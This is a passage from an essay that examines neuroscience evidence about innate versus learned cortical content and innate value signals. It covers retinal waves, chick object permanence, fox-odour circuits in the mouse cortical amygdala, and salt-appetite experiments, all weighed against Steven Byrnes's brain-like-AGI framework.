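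Byrnes can explain this without assuming that the cortex contains moral values at birth. A child who cannot represent other people's reactions, or an action's later results, lacks the concepts that a value such as fairness could attach to, even if the innate social drives are intact. An adult has already acquired these concepts and may have stored much of that knowledge elsewhere in the brain.

Someone who believes in innate cortical content can reply that the damage destroyed an evolved system for social and moral judgement. They can add that if the cortex were a general learner, another part might have taken over in the years since infancy. Byrnes could answer that other areas lack the right long-range connections, since he agrees that the genome specifies these. The difference between early and late damage also fits his account better than it fits a moral module that stays in one place,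 because adult damage to such a module should remove moral reasoning too. But an innate system that teaches the rest of the brain during childhood could also explain this difference.

On Pessoa's network view, the lesion could have changed what the children found rewarding or painful in the first place. The patients' abnormal bodily responses to punishment fit that view, but they also fit a failure to predict punishment. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare responses to an immediate painful stimulus with responses to a learned warning. Even the basic pattern is uncertain, because there were only two patients.

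### The lesions that would do most damage

The strongest evidence against the learned world model would be an unlearned ability that needs the cortex to guide it. Suppose chicks still tracked hidden objects after researchers had altered their retinal activity in the egg. Byrnes's explanation would fail if silencing the chick's equivalent of the cortex then abolished the tracking but left the chick able to see, walk and approach a visible object. The silencing would have to prevent tracking the first time the chick was tested, before the area could learn from the task.

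The strongest evidence against innate reward would be a finding that removing the cortex changed what newborn animals found rewarding. For example, rat pups without a cortex might still suck and feel warmth normally but no longer learn to approach a smell paired with milk or warmth. The experimenters would have to show that the pups could still learn about smells in other ways, to rule out that the lesion had damaged learning instead of reward.

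The strongest lesion evidence against values being attached to learned concepts would come from cutting a single pathway from the cortex to the hypothalamus in animals that had never met another member of their species. Suppose intact animals raised the same way sought company at the first meeting, but animals without the pathway didn't, even though they could still tell a companion from an object and still wanted food and warmth. If the pathway also started from the same cells in every animal and formed regardless of what activity had reached the cortex, the genome would have wired a value directly to a concept.

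## What the cortex contains before experience

To find out what a newborn animal's cortex contains, researchers record from it before the animal has had any experience, or change the input it receives and see whether it develops differently. Removing the cortex shows only which abilities an animal keeps without it.

A useful response in an inexperienced cortex could have three explanations. The first is innate content, meaning connections that the genome sets up to do a particular job regardless of the activity that passes through them. The second is early learning from activity that the body itself generates. The third is an innate bias, such as a learning rule that picks up smooth motion much faster than sudden jumps, which would let the cortex learn the response from very little data. Only innate content contradicts Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

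### Neurons that prefer edges

In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of kittens that had never seen a pattern. Some neurons already responded more to a line at one angle than to lines at other angles. Other laboratories have since found this orientation selectivity in ferrets and mice at about the time their eyes open.

In 2013, Ho Ko and colleagues at University College London found that neurons in the mouse visual cortex were already highly selective at eye opening, but those with similar preferences were no more likely than others to connect to one another. These preferential connections appeared later. So the like-to-like wiring that the MICrONS project mapped in an adult mouse probably isn't part of the starting design, at least between neighbouring cells.

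The selectivity itself still needs explaining. The neuroscientist who commented under Byrnes's post cited it as an objection, and Byrnes asked whether it would appear without the spontaneous waves of activity that cross the retina. The neuroscientist replied that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex. In one strain of mutant mice, the waves continue but retinal cells fire less synchronously. These mice develop abnormal responses in the visual cortex and fail to follow moving stripes. In ferrets, Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker silenced the visual cortex during the weeks when orientation selectivity normally matures, and the selectivity stayed immature.

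Silencing experiments are hard to interpret, however, because neurons may need some activity just to stay healthy and keep their connections. A silenced neuron may fail to become selective because it had no activity to learn from, or because it developed poorly. Changing the pattern of activity while keeping the amount the same gives better evidence.

### How a wave could train a neuron

A small example shows how waves could produce a preference for edges. Four retinal cells form a square, with A above C on the left and B above D on the right. A vertical wavefront moving rightwards sets off A and C together, then B and D. A horizontal wavefront moving downwards sets off A and B together, then C and D.

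A cortical neuron receives input from all four. Its connection strengths start out nearly equal, at 0.28 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.26 for C and 0.24 for D, and it fires when its total input exceeds 0.52. Only A and C together reach that, with 0.54. Each time the neuron fires, its connections shift towards the pattern that set it off:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(xᵢ − wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the strength of connection i, xᵢ is 0.5 for each of the two active cells and 0 for the others, and α is the learning rate, say 0.5. After one wave the strengths are 0.39, 0.11, 0.38 and 0.12. A vertical edge on the left now gives an input of 0.77, while a horizontal edge still gives 0.50. After a second wave the vertical edge gives about 0.89. The neuron has become an edge detector before the eye has opened.

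The genome supplied the waves and the learning rule, but not the final strengths. A neighbouring neuron that started with B slightly stronger than C would have come to prefer horizontal edges. If every wave had been vertical, no neuron would have learned to prefer horizontal edges, whereas innate horizontal detectors would have appeared regardless. In 2008 Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field tried a more realistic version by feeding simulated waves to the kind of algorithm that learns edge detectors from photographs. It learned similar detectors from the waves.

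Evolution can also shape the waves. Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported in 2021 that for a few days before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to cross the retina in the direction the scene will move when the mouse walks forward. Disrupting that direction changed how neurons in the superior colliculus later responded to motion. This is a slight problem for Byrnes's account, which puts the colliculus in the steering subsystem, though he could reply that the activity only tunes a circuit whose purpose the genome has already fixed.

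The finding is compatible with both views of the cortex. Byrnes can say that wave-trained edge detectors are learned from scratch, because their content depends on data. Someone who believes in evolutionary pretraining can answer that evolution produced the data. They would still disagree about values. In the example, a tiny difference in starting strengths decided which edge the neuron came to prefer, so the genome could not specify in advance which neuron to connect to an innate reaction.

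### Sequences that come before events

In the hippocampus, neurons called place cells each fire when an animal is in a certain spot, so they fire in order as it runs along a track. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that some of this order was already present in mice at rest, before they had run the track. They called it preplay. On this view, the hippocampus already has sequences and attaches a new track to one of them.

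Preplay is hard to establish because some firing sequences during rest will match later ones by chance. Five cells can fire in 120 orders, and researchers usually count a match in either direction, so a random sequence has a 1 in 60 chance of matching. Three hundred bursts of activity during rest would therefore produce about five perfect matches without any preplay. When Delia Silva, Ting Feng and David Foster tested for preplay in rats in 2015, they found no more matches than chance would predict. Dragoi and Tonegawa's mice were also adults that had already learned about other places.

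Recordings from people have the same limitation. *Backbone spiking sequence as a basis for preplay, replay, and default states* examined neurons in the temporal lobes of six adults during a memory task. The neurons tended to fire in an average order, which the distances between them helped to predict, but these adults already had decades of experience.

Brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, avoid most of that problem because they have no eyes, ears or body. In 2025, van der Molen and colleagues reported that neurons in human organoids fire in sequences, with some neurons keeping a rigid order and others being more flexible. They found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cortical neurons that had been separated and regrown in a dish. The sequences therefore seem to depend on the architecture that tissue builds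 as it develops.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), adds that these instructions are "for understanding the world", which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Nobody has shown that an organoid's sequences represent anything or would help an animal do anything. The sequences are evidence of innate structure, which Byrnes accepts, and they might make some things easier to learn. An organoid's firing can also change its connections, so the experiment rules out only learning from the outside world.

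*Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* likewise found that two types of organoid developed different patterns of connected activity without outside input. The difference correlated with how many of one type of inhibitory neuron they contained. A genome that controls the mix of cell types can therefore influence how a network behaves, but that is much less than giving it a concept of an object or a face.

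### Fish that grew up without neural activity

Much stronger evidence of innate content comes from zebrafish. A larval zebrafish swims along with a moving scene, which stops a current from carrying it away. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised larvae in the dark and found that this response developed as usual. They then raised others in an anaesthetic that blocks neurons' electrical signals. After they washed out the anaesthetic, the fish could swim and responded with 75–90% accuracy.

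Development alone had built a circuit in these fish that responds to a moving image with a suitable movement. Waves of neural activity could not have trained it, because the fish's neurons had not been firing. This refutes the general idea that a brain needs activity to wire itself for useful behaviour. It doesn't count against Byrnes's view, however, because the response depends mainly on the midbrain and hindbrain, where he expects such circuits.

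Activity does matter for another part of the fish's visual system, the optic tectum, the counterpart of the superior colliculus. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that the tectum's basic pattern of connections emerges without input from the eyes, but that visual experience affects the finer structure. Even in a mostly innate region, whether the wiring counts as innate can therefore depend on the level of detail examined.

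No one has done the same experiment on a mammal's cortex. In 2000, Matthijs Verhage and colleagues described the nearest equivalent, mutant mice whose neurons cannot release neurotransmitters. Their brains still formed normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses before birth. But the mice died at birth, so nobody could test whether any of those synapses were useful.

### Rerouted eyes and hidden faces

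If the cortex gets its content from its input, a different input should give it different content. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in newborn ferrets. The researchers destroyed the usual targets of the optic nerve on one side of the brain and cut off sound signals to a relay in the thalamus. Nerve fibres from the eye then grew into that relay, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

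Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex became selective for the orientation of lines and formed a map of orientations, although the map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex. The ferrets could also use the rewired cortex to see. The team trained them to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the lights only to the normal half of the brain. When a light then appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights.

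These experiments show that auditory cortex can learn to process visual input, which is hard to explain if the genome builds a finished sound processor there. But they don't show that normal visual cortex starts out empty, because evolution could have given it a head start that auditory cortex lacks. The rewired cortex's rougher map might reflect that lack. Ferrets' eyes stay closed for about a month after birth, so the rewired cortex also received weeks of retinal waves before it received any images.

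Faces are a better test of a specific concept. Adult monkeys and people have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. In a 2017 study, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard hand-reared three monkeys while wearing welders' masks, so the monkeys never saw a face. Later brain scans showed no normal face patches in these monkeys, but did show patches for hands, which they had seen constantly. The monkeys also tended to look at hands in pictures, whereas other monkeys look at faces.

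Face patches may be innate but have withered during the monkeys' year without faces, since an eye that is kept covered loses much of its influence on the cortex. Withering would not explain why the deprived monkeys lacked the usual interest in faces, but the evidence about that interest conflicts. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys raised without faces for six months or more preferred pictures of faces the first time they saw them. If Sugita is right, the preference could come from a detector outside the cortex, as Byrnes supposes for human newborns, or from innate knowledge inside it.

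The position of the face patches also challenges the argument that the genome cannot locate a learned concept. Arcaro and Livingstone found that newborn monkeys already have orderly maps of the visual field, even in the areas where face patches later appear. Monkeys look straight at faces, so the patches tend to form where the cortex represents the centre of gaze. A learned concept can therefore form in roughly the same place in every animal, and a genome could in principle make use of that. The location would be an unreliable guide, though, because the same cortex may come to respond to hands if the monkey sees no faces.

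Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues scanned 130 awake two-month-old infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories. Activity patterns in the part of the cortex that recognises objects already differed between categories. Other researchers have found regions in infants a few months old that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes.

Many psychologists had expected this to take longer than two months, but two months still includes more than two million waking seconds. In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues tested newborns one to four days old, who had much less experience. Scalp electrodes recorded a stronger response to a face-like pattern than to the same pattern upside down, and part of the signal seemed to come from the cortex. This weakens the idea that newborns process faces only below the cortex. It doesn't show that the cortex recognised the pattern by itself, since the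 colliculus can pass signals to it through the thalamus.

### Chicks in an impossible world

Researchers can control what newborn chicks see much more tightly. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) reports that chicks looked for a hidden object behind the correct screen even after seeing it reappear thousands of times behind the wrong one. Object permanence is the expectation that a hidden thing still exists. Before the tests, the first group of chicks had never seen anything hide the object. Even their food was loose grain in clear troughs, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does.

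These chicks also faced a harder test. A screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side, so the chicks had last seen the object in the middle. Seven of the eight still went to the correct screen. Their preference was strong in the first minute and weak in the second.

In the second experiment, the impossible world was as predictable as the natural one, because the object always reappeared behind the other screen. A flexible learner should therefore have gone to that screen. None of the chicks did, and they got no feedback during the test trials because the screens never dropped to reveal the object.

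The experiment had only four chicks in each condition, so it could have missed a modest difference between the groups. The basic preference is much less likely to have been due to chance, because the chicks averaged more than 1,600 trials each and every one favoured the natural screen.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and strongly biases later learning. They suggest that it might begin with retinal waves. These are compact patches of activity that move along connected paths, so the first data to reach the visual system already resemble objects. Many synapses strengthen when one neuron fires just before another, which favours patterns that follow each other smoothly in time. If a critical period then ended, the expectation that objects persist could become fixed before the chick saw anything.

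Byrnes gives that explanation some credit in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, and admits he doesn't know whether thousands of examples over four days is a lot or a little. The innate midbrain circuit he prefers as an explanation would continually estimate how likely each part of the visual field is to contain something worth looking at, and how likely it is to contain something worth approaching. The estimates would update with new visual evidence and shift along with any movement in the scene. Such a circuit guides a chick well only in a world where things don't teleport, and it would not learn that they can, even if the chick saw it happen.

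The sketch can also explain the harder test, in which the screen slides away with the object behind it, because the estimate for "something to approach" would move with the screen. It is harder to reconcile with an earlier finding from the same laboratory, which Wood and colleagues mention. Chicks that grow up watching an object jump about in full view do badly at object permanence. A circuit that doesn't learn should be unaffected by what the chicks watched. Byrnes could answer that these chicks became less attached to the erratic object and so had less reason to look for it, but he would need to show that.

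### The smell of a fox

Innate reactions to smells are harder for Byrnes to explain, because researchers have traced such a reaction through tissue that he assigns to the learning subsystem. A laboratory mouse avoids the smell of a fox even though neither it nor its recent ancestors have encountered one. It could not have learned that foxes are dangerous from retinal waves or from experience in its cage.

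Each sensory neuron in the nose has one type of receptor. In every mouse, neurons with the same type send their signals to the same spots in the olfactory bulb, a structure at the front of the brain. Fibres from each spot run to the piriform cortex, which helps mice learn about odours, and to the cortical amygdala, a small area on the underside of the brain. In the piriform cortex they spread out with no apparent pattern, but in the cortical amygdala they end in roughly the same place in every animal.

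Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested whether mice need this second route. They put each mouse in a chamber with a scent in one quarter, where a mouse indifferent to the scent would spend 25% of its time. They had used a virus to give neurons in the olfactory bulb a protein that silences them under yellow light. By shining the light on the far ends of these neurons in one area, they could cut off the bulb's input to that area without cutting it off elsewhere.

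Eleven mice spent about 9% of their time in the quarter that smelled of fox when the light was off, and about 23% when it was on in the cortical amygdala. The light had almost eliminated their avoidance, which returned when it was switched off again. It also eliminated their attraction to an ingredient of rose oil. Silencing neurons inside the cortical amygdala greatly reduced avoidance of fox odour too. Light in the piriform cortex had no such effect, although it may not have reached enough of that much larger area.

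Root and colleagues also labelled the neurons in the cortical amygdala that responded to an odour, and later switched those neurons on with light whenever the mouse entered one quarter of an unscented chamber. Mice avoided the quarter if the labelled neurons had responded to fox odour and preferred it if those neurons had responded to rose. The two groups of neurons hardly overlapped.

The mice had smelled the odours while the researchers were labelling the neurons, so they might have learned something from that exposure. Learning does not explain the silencing experiment as easily. Even if a mouse had learned to avoid fox odour after its first encounter, an innate route that bypassed the cortical amygdala should have kept working when the light silenced that region.

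### Where the value is

Twelve years later, *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* mapped the circuit in more detail. Howe, Chan and colleagues stimulated neurons at different points along the cortical amygdala, with no odour present. Stimulating the front made mice avoid a place, stimulating the back attracted them to it, and the effect changed gradually in between.

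Gene activity also changed from front to back. At the front, 88% of the excitatory neurons used the gene VGluT2, while at the back 97% used the related gene VGluT1. The front sent more of its output to the medial amygdala, which takes part in defensive behaviour, and the back sent more to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. When the team silenced neurons that project to the accumbens, mice lost their attraction to rose odour but still avoided fox odour. When the team silenced those that project to the medial amygdala, mice avoided fox odour less but were still attracted to rose odour.

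Where the neurons projected predicted behaviour better than which genes they expressed. Silencing the VGluT2 neurons left avoidance of fox odour intact, and Howe and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that this fit poorly with their other results. Further tracing showed that some neurons projecting to the medial amygdala don't appear to use VGluT2. Stimulating thousands of neurons at once is unnatural, but the effect was about as strong when the researchers activated only a few hundred.

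The recordings are more puzzling. In *Population Coding in an Innately Relevant Olfactory Area*, Iurilli and Datta (2017) found that odours activated scattered groups of neurons in the cortical amygdala, much as they do in the piriform cortex. They didn't find separate neurons for good and bad smells, which one might expect if the region attaches innate values to odours. Howe and colleagues used longer exposures, recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice and also found that activity identified the odour but not whether it was attractive.

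They suggest that the value may be encoded in where the active neurons send their signals. Suppose fox odour activates 100 neurons, of which 60 project to the medial amygdala and 40 to the accumbens, while rose activates a different 100, of which 40 project to the amygdala and 60 to the accumbens. A researcher who didn't know where the neurons project could tell the two groups apart but not which odour was good or bad, even though the amygdala would receive more signals from fox odour and the accumbens more from rose. Recordings from neurons with known destinations could test this, but the team has not made them. The mice also couldn't move their heads and showed no clear approach or avoidance, so the existing recordings may have missed signals that appear only when a mouse can act.

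In the Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior*, Datta offers another way to reconcile the wiring with the recordings. He compares the cortical amygdala to a switchboard whose switches start in set positions, such as "avoid" for fox odor, though learning can later reset them. If he is right, this part of the brain learns but starts with useful settings, so it wouldn't count as learning from scratch by Byrnes's definition.

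### What Byrnes can reply

Byrnes recognised the problem in a 2023 post, *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. His theory requires smell signals to reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through the cortex, which he expects would scramble them, but he struggled to find such a route in mammals. He gave 60% odds that closer study would lead him to move the medial amygdala into the steering subsystem, 50% that a little-noticed 2018 paper was right about a direct connection from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus, and 20% to something else. The figures add up to more than 100% because more than one of these possibilities could be true.

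He later added other candidates. In November 2023 he suggested that the medial amygdala might be a learning circuit that initially passes each input to a matching output, until experience changes it. In December he learned of an unusual group of cells in the rodent olfactory bulb that seem to handle predator odours and pheromones and connect to an area he already counted as steering. In August 2024 he found a second paper reporting a direct connection to the hypothalamus. By October 2025, in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, he was still "mildly confused" but had moved on to other work.

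None of these suggestions directly addresses the silencing experiment. A direct line from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus would bypass the cortical amygdala, so mice should have kept avoiding fox odour when Root and colleagues silenced that area. The direct line might serve other reactions. *Immobility responses are induced by photoactivation of single glomerular species* found that activating a single type of fox-odour input made mice stop moving but not avoid the place, so fear of foxes has at least two parts, which might use different routes. But freezing also declined in Root's silenced mice.

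Moving the medial amygdala wouldn't be enough either, because the signal passes through the cortical amygdala first. Byrnes could also move the front of the cortical amygdala. Whole-brain atlases give him some reason to, because they group the front with the medial amygdala based on gene activity. But they group the back with the evolutionarily older parts of the cortex. The pathway for attraction to the smell of rose runs from the back to the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes includes in the striatum. To protect the claim by redrawing the border, he would have to exclude tissue that looks like cortex, and perhaps part of the striatum too.

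A better reply, which he doesn't make in these posts, is that neurons in the nose might fire spontaneously before birth. A weak direct connection to the hypothalamus might then produce a "danger" signal whenever the fox channel was active. The cortical amygdala could learn to predict that signal, like any other Thought Assessor, and the hypothalamus could come to rely on the prediction. Silencing the cortical amygdala in an adult would then abolish a reaction that it had learned in the womb.

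Even if that is wrong and the connections are innate, this would weaken his wider argument only slightly. The cortical amygdala occupies about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, and he expects a few minor exceptions. More importantly, fox odour is not a learned concept. Its receptor has a fixed place in the bulb, and the bulb has fixed connections to the cortical amygdala, so the genome can specify a response to it in a way that it can't for "debt". Innate connections would still show that useful innate wiring can pass through cortex-like tissue, making it less safe to assume that the rest of the cortex has none.

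### Changing the lesson before birth

To separate innate content from early learning, an experimenter would have to replace the brain's spontaneous activity, not just stop it. Chicks would suit this experiment because their abilities appear soon after hatching. Researchers could make cells in the embryo's retina sensitive to light, suppress the natural waves of activity, and use a projector to play artificial ones into the egg. All groups would receive the same amount of activity, so a lack of it wouldn't leave any group with unhealthy neurons.

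| Artificial waves in the egg | If object permanence is innate content | If the chick learns it before hatching | If the chick has only an innate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that move smoothly | Chicks go to the correct screen | Chicks go to the correct screen | Chicks go to the correct screen |
| Patches that vanish and reappear elsewhere | Chicks still go to the correct screen | Chicks show no preference, or expect objects to jump | Chicks fail at first, but learn about smooth movement faster than about jumps |
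| Random flicker with no patches | Chicks still go to the correct screen | Chicks show no preference | Chicks fail at first, but learn about smooth movement quickly |

If chicks from all three groups passed, silencing the chick's equivalent of the cortex during the first test would show whether the innate content was in that region or in the midbrain.

The matching experiment on smell would be simpler. Researchers could switch off a mouse's fox-odour receptors before they first become active, switch them back on while the mouse is young, and then expose it to the odour for the first time. If the mouse avoided the smell, but only while its cortical amygdala was working, that area could not have learned in the womb what the smell meant.

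## Where the brain's value signals come from and what they attach to

All mice react to the smell of a fox in much the same way, but adult animals also want and fear many things they had to learn about. Researchers can test whether innate circuits train these learned values, and whether the values attach to learned concepts. They can record from the cells that signal a drive or a value, or switch those cells on and off, while the animal's needs and expectations change.

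### Drives in the hypothalamus

Neuroscientists have studied hunger more closely than any other drive. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when a mouse is short of energy. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and destroying them makes a mouse stop eating.

Byrnes's claim concerns learning as well as eating. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided places where researchers switched these neurons on, and came to prefer flavours and places paired with switching them off. So reducing activity in one type of cell that the genome can specify can create a liking for something as arbitrary as a flavour. This is some of the most direct evidence for an innate teaching signal, although the mice were adults and some of what normally drives these cells may be learned.

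The need for company seems to work in a similar way. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described two groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus. One is active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins its companions. Mice had to touch other mice to satisfy the need. Touch is the sort of crude cue that Byrnes's argument requires, because an innate circuit can detect it without a concept of a companion.

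Dulac's earlier work on the galanin cells that drive parenting suggests that an animal can have the circuit for a drive it doesn't show. According to Scientific American, the circuit is nearly identical in male and female mice but isn't always active in males. A virgin male that attacks pups therefore seems to have much of the circuitry for looking after them.

### States that outlast their causes

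Four studies from David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, described in The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, suggest that the hypothalamus is less like a panel of switches than these experiments can make it seem. The laboratory recorded from a group of hypothalamic cells that can make a male mouse attack its cagemates. Individual cells didn't fire consistently during attacks, but the activity of the whole group followed a single hidden quantity. This quantity appeared when the mouse smelled an intruder, rose as it became more aggressive, and stayed high after the intruder had left.

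A simple rule for such a quantity is

x ← λx + u

where x is the strength of the state, u is the provocation in the latest second, and λ is the share of the old state that survives each second. If λ is 0.5, a provocation of 1 has almost vanished after ten seconds. If λ is 0.99, more than half of it is left after a minute. A network with λ very close to 1 can settle at any of a continuous range of levels, and mathematicians call this a line attractor.

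Anderson's group also tested whether the cells produce the state or only reflect it. They held mice still and let them watch other mice fight, which was enough to bring on the state. Later, with no fight in view, they used light to reactivate some of the cells involved, and the whole group of cells gradually returned to the state and left it slowly. Females have a similar state for sexual arousal, but only during the receptive stages of their cycle. Moderate hunger makes a male enter the aggressive state faster, but starvation eliminates it.

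Anderson told The Transmitter that the brain mechanisms of emotion and cognition may be more closely related than people have thought. The state amounts to one slowly changing number, much like Byrnes's example of a circuit that counts a mouse's victories, so it doesn't make the hypothalamus a learning system in his sense. But b, the state of the body in the formula for innate reward, has to include the recent past. An experimenter who ignored this might give a mouse the same taste or shove twice, see two different reward signals, and wrongly conclude that learning had changed the formula.

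### Hunger cells that go quiet before the first bite

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that AgRP neurons respond to food that a mouse hasn't eaten yet. They gave the neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Most researchers had thought that these neurons tracked only hormones and nutrients in the blood, which change slowly.

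When a fasted mouse got a pellet of ordinary food, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, and 96% of that fall happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect, while peanut butter produced a fall of 54%. Peanut butter that the mouse could see and smell but not eat still lowered the signal by 39% after two minutes. The smell alone had a much smaller effect, which wore off within eight minutes. When the researchers took the food away, the cells became active again, though far more slowly than they had gone quiet.

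Byrnes would expect something like this, because in his scheme the hypothalamus can act on a learned prediction of a meal as if the meal had begun. If a fall in these cells' activity is rewarding, finding food is rewarding before the animal tastes it.

But the prediction may not be learned. The fall appeared on each mouse's first trial, without training. The mice had eaten the pellets all their lives and had met peanut butter before the test, so they could have learned to recognise both. But chocolate was new to them, and it also reduced the cells' activity the first time. Mice may have an inborn response to the smell of rich food, or they may have generalised from foods they knew. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes another group of neurons that responds to food smells and reduces eating, so appetite may not need much of a world model to change before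 a meal.

The best sign of learning in the experiment is that the response to chocolate got faster, taking 40 seconds to reach about two-thirds of its full size in the first trial but 17 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues suggest only that learned associations may contribute. A stronger test would use a tone that predicts food for some mice but not for others. If the tone quietened the hunger cells only in the first group, a learned prediction must have reached the steering subsystem.

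### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment with very salty water shows more clearly how a learned prediction can interact with an innate need. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber with three metal levers. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

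After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever when it first appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one. After several days with normal salt levels, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

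The rats had only ever found this salt disgusting, so the lever's new value could not have come from a memory of enjoying it. Theories make different predictions about this result.

| Theory | What the lever's value depends on | First sight of the lever when short of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | The rewards and punishments that followed the lever in the past | Still bad |
| Planning with remembered outcomes | The expected outcome, and how good that outcome was before | Still bad |
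| Incentive salience | A memory that the lever means saltiness, combined with the present state of the brain | Good at once |
| Homeostatic reward applied to a predicted taste | The expected taste, and the body's present shortage | Good at once |
| Byrnes's account | A learned prediction of salt, which an innate circuit judges by the body's present need | Good at once |

The rule from the cake example is a stored-value theory. Suppose training had brought the lever's value to −0.9. If the rat then tasted the salt and found it worth +1, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the lever's value only to 0.05. But the rats were already chewing the lever before they tasted the salt again.

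Berridge's own theory, incentive salience, says that the brain recalculates how much it wants something each time a cue appears. In the version that can turn a bad cue into a good one, and leaving out any later rewards,

wanting = r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in the past and κ represents the brain's present state. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If r is −1 and κ rises to about 7.4, the logarithm is 2 and the lever's value becomes +1.

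The formula allows the reversal but doesn't explain why it affected only the salt lever. A general rise in κ should have made the sugar lever more attractive too, though the rats may already have been approaching it about as much as they could. The brain has to know both that the lever means salt and that the body lacks salt. Robinson and Berridge accept the first point and say the rats must have used a sensory memory of saltiness. How the brain knows that the body lacks salt is hard to explain without an innate rule.

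In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor learns that the lever predicts imminent salt, and that its output is the same whatever the rat's condition. The steering subsystem receives that output and evaluates it as bad if the rat is well nourished and good if it is salt-deprived, so the evaluation can change without any change in the learned part.

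Byrnes isn't sure of this. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they lack it, and then generalised to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. He thinks this explanation is less likely but worth checking, which researchers could do by raising rats on a diet that never let their salt levels fall.

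We also don't know how much of the reversal depends on dopamine. In a separate set of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the salt deficiency together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens, which receives a lot of dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there affected how much water animals drank but not their appetite for salt. Wanting salt and wanting a lever that stands for salt may depend on different circuits.

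### Why thirsty rats did not press for sugar water

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. The others did not, as if they didn't know that a sweet drink would quench their thirst.

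Byrnes explains the difference by how far ahead each kind of prediction reaches. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that had pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. He proposes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as tasting salt, reach only seconds ahead. The general prediction of how well things are going can reach much further, but the brain has to learn from experience what is good in each state of the body. In the sugar-water experiment, the learning subsystem predicted the drink and the steering subsystem registered the thirst, but no signal connected the two in time.

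Balleine's data partly support this. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing a lever for food but seldom opened the flap where the food would be. Their current appetite affected the step closest to eating but not the earlier one. The smell of food at the flap could explain that result, but Byrnes reports that a later study by the same researchers also found that experience matters more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

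Dickinson gave a human example from a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he neared the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he himself had oversimplified this case. After gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the mere thought of it, so some bodily predictions in people must apply more widely than Byrnes had supposed.

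In a rather awkward result from a 1983 experiment, salt-deprived rats did press a lever more even though the salt water was some distance away. The researchers had also trained a second group, whose lever opened a door to plain water while the door to the salt water opened by itself. Both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes suggests that the chamber as a whole led the rats to expect salt, which made them generally eager, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

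That fits the result quite well, but it also shows how flexible the theory is. Byrnes himself says that experiments of this kind are hard to interpret even for someone who accepts his framework. A prediction made in advance would be more convincing. If some rats learned that salt water arrives 20 seconds after the lever has withdrawn, and other behaviour confirmed that they had learned it, Byrnes should expect them to be much less eager for the lever when first deprived of salt. There is no obvious reason to expect that under a theory in which rats simply consult a world model and then check their needs.

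### A value that no reward had taught

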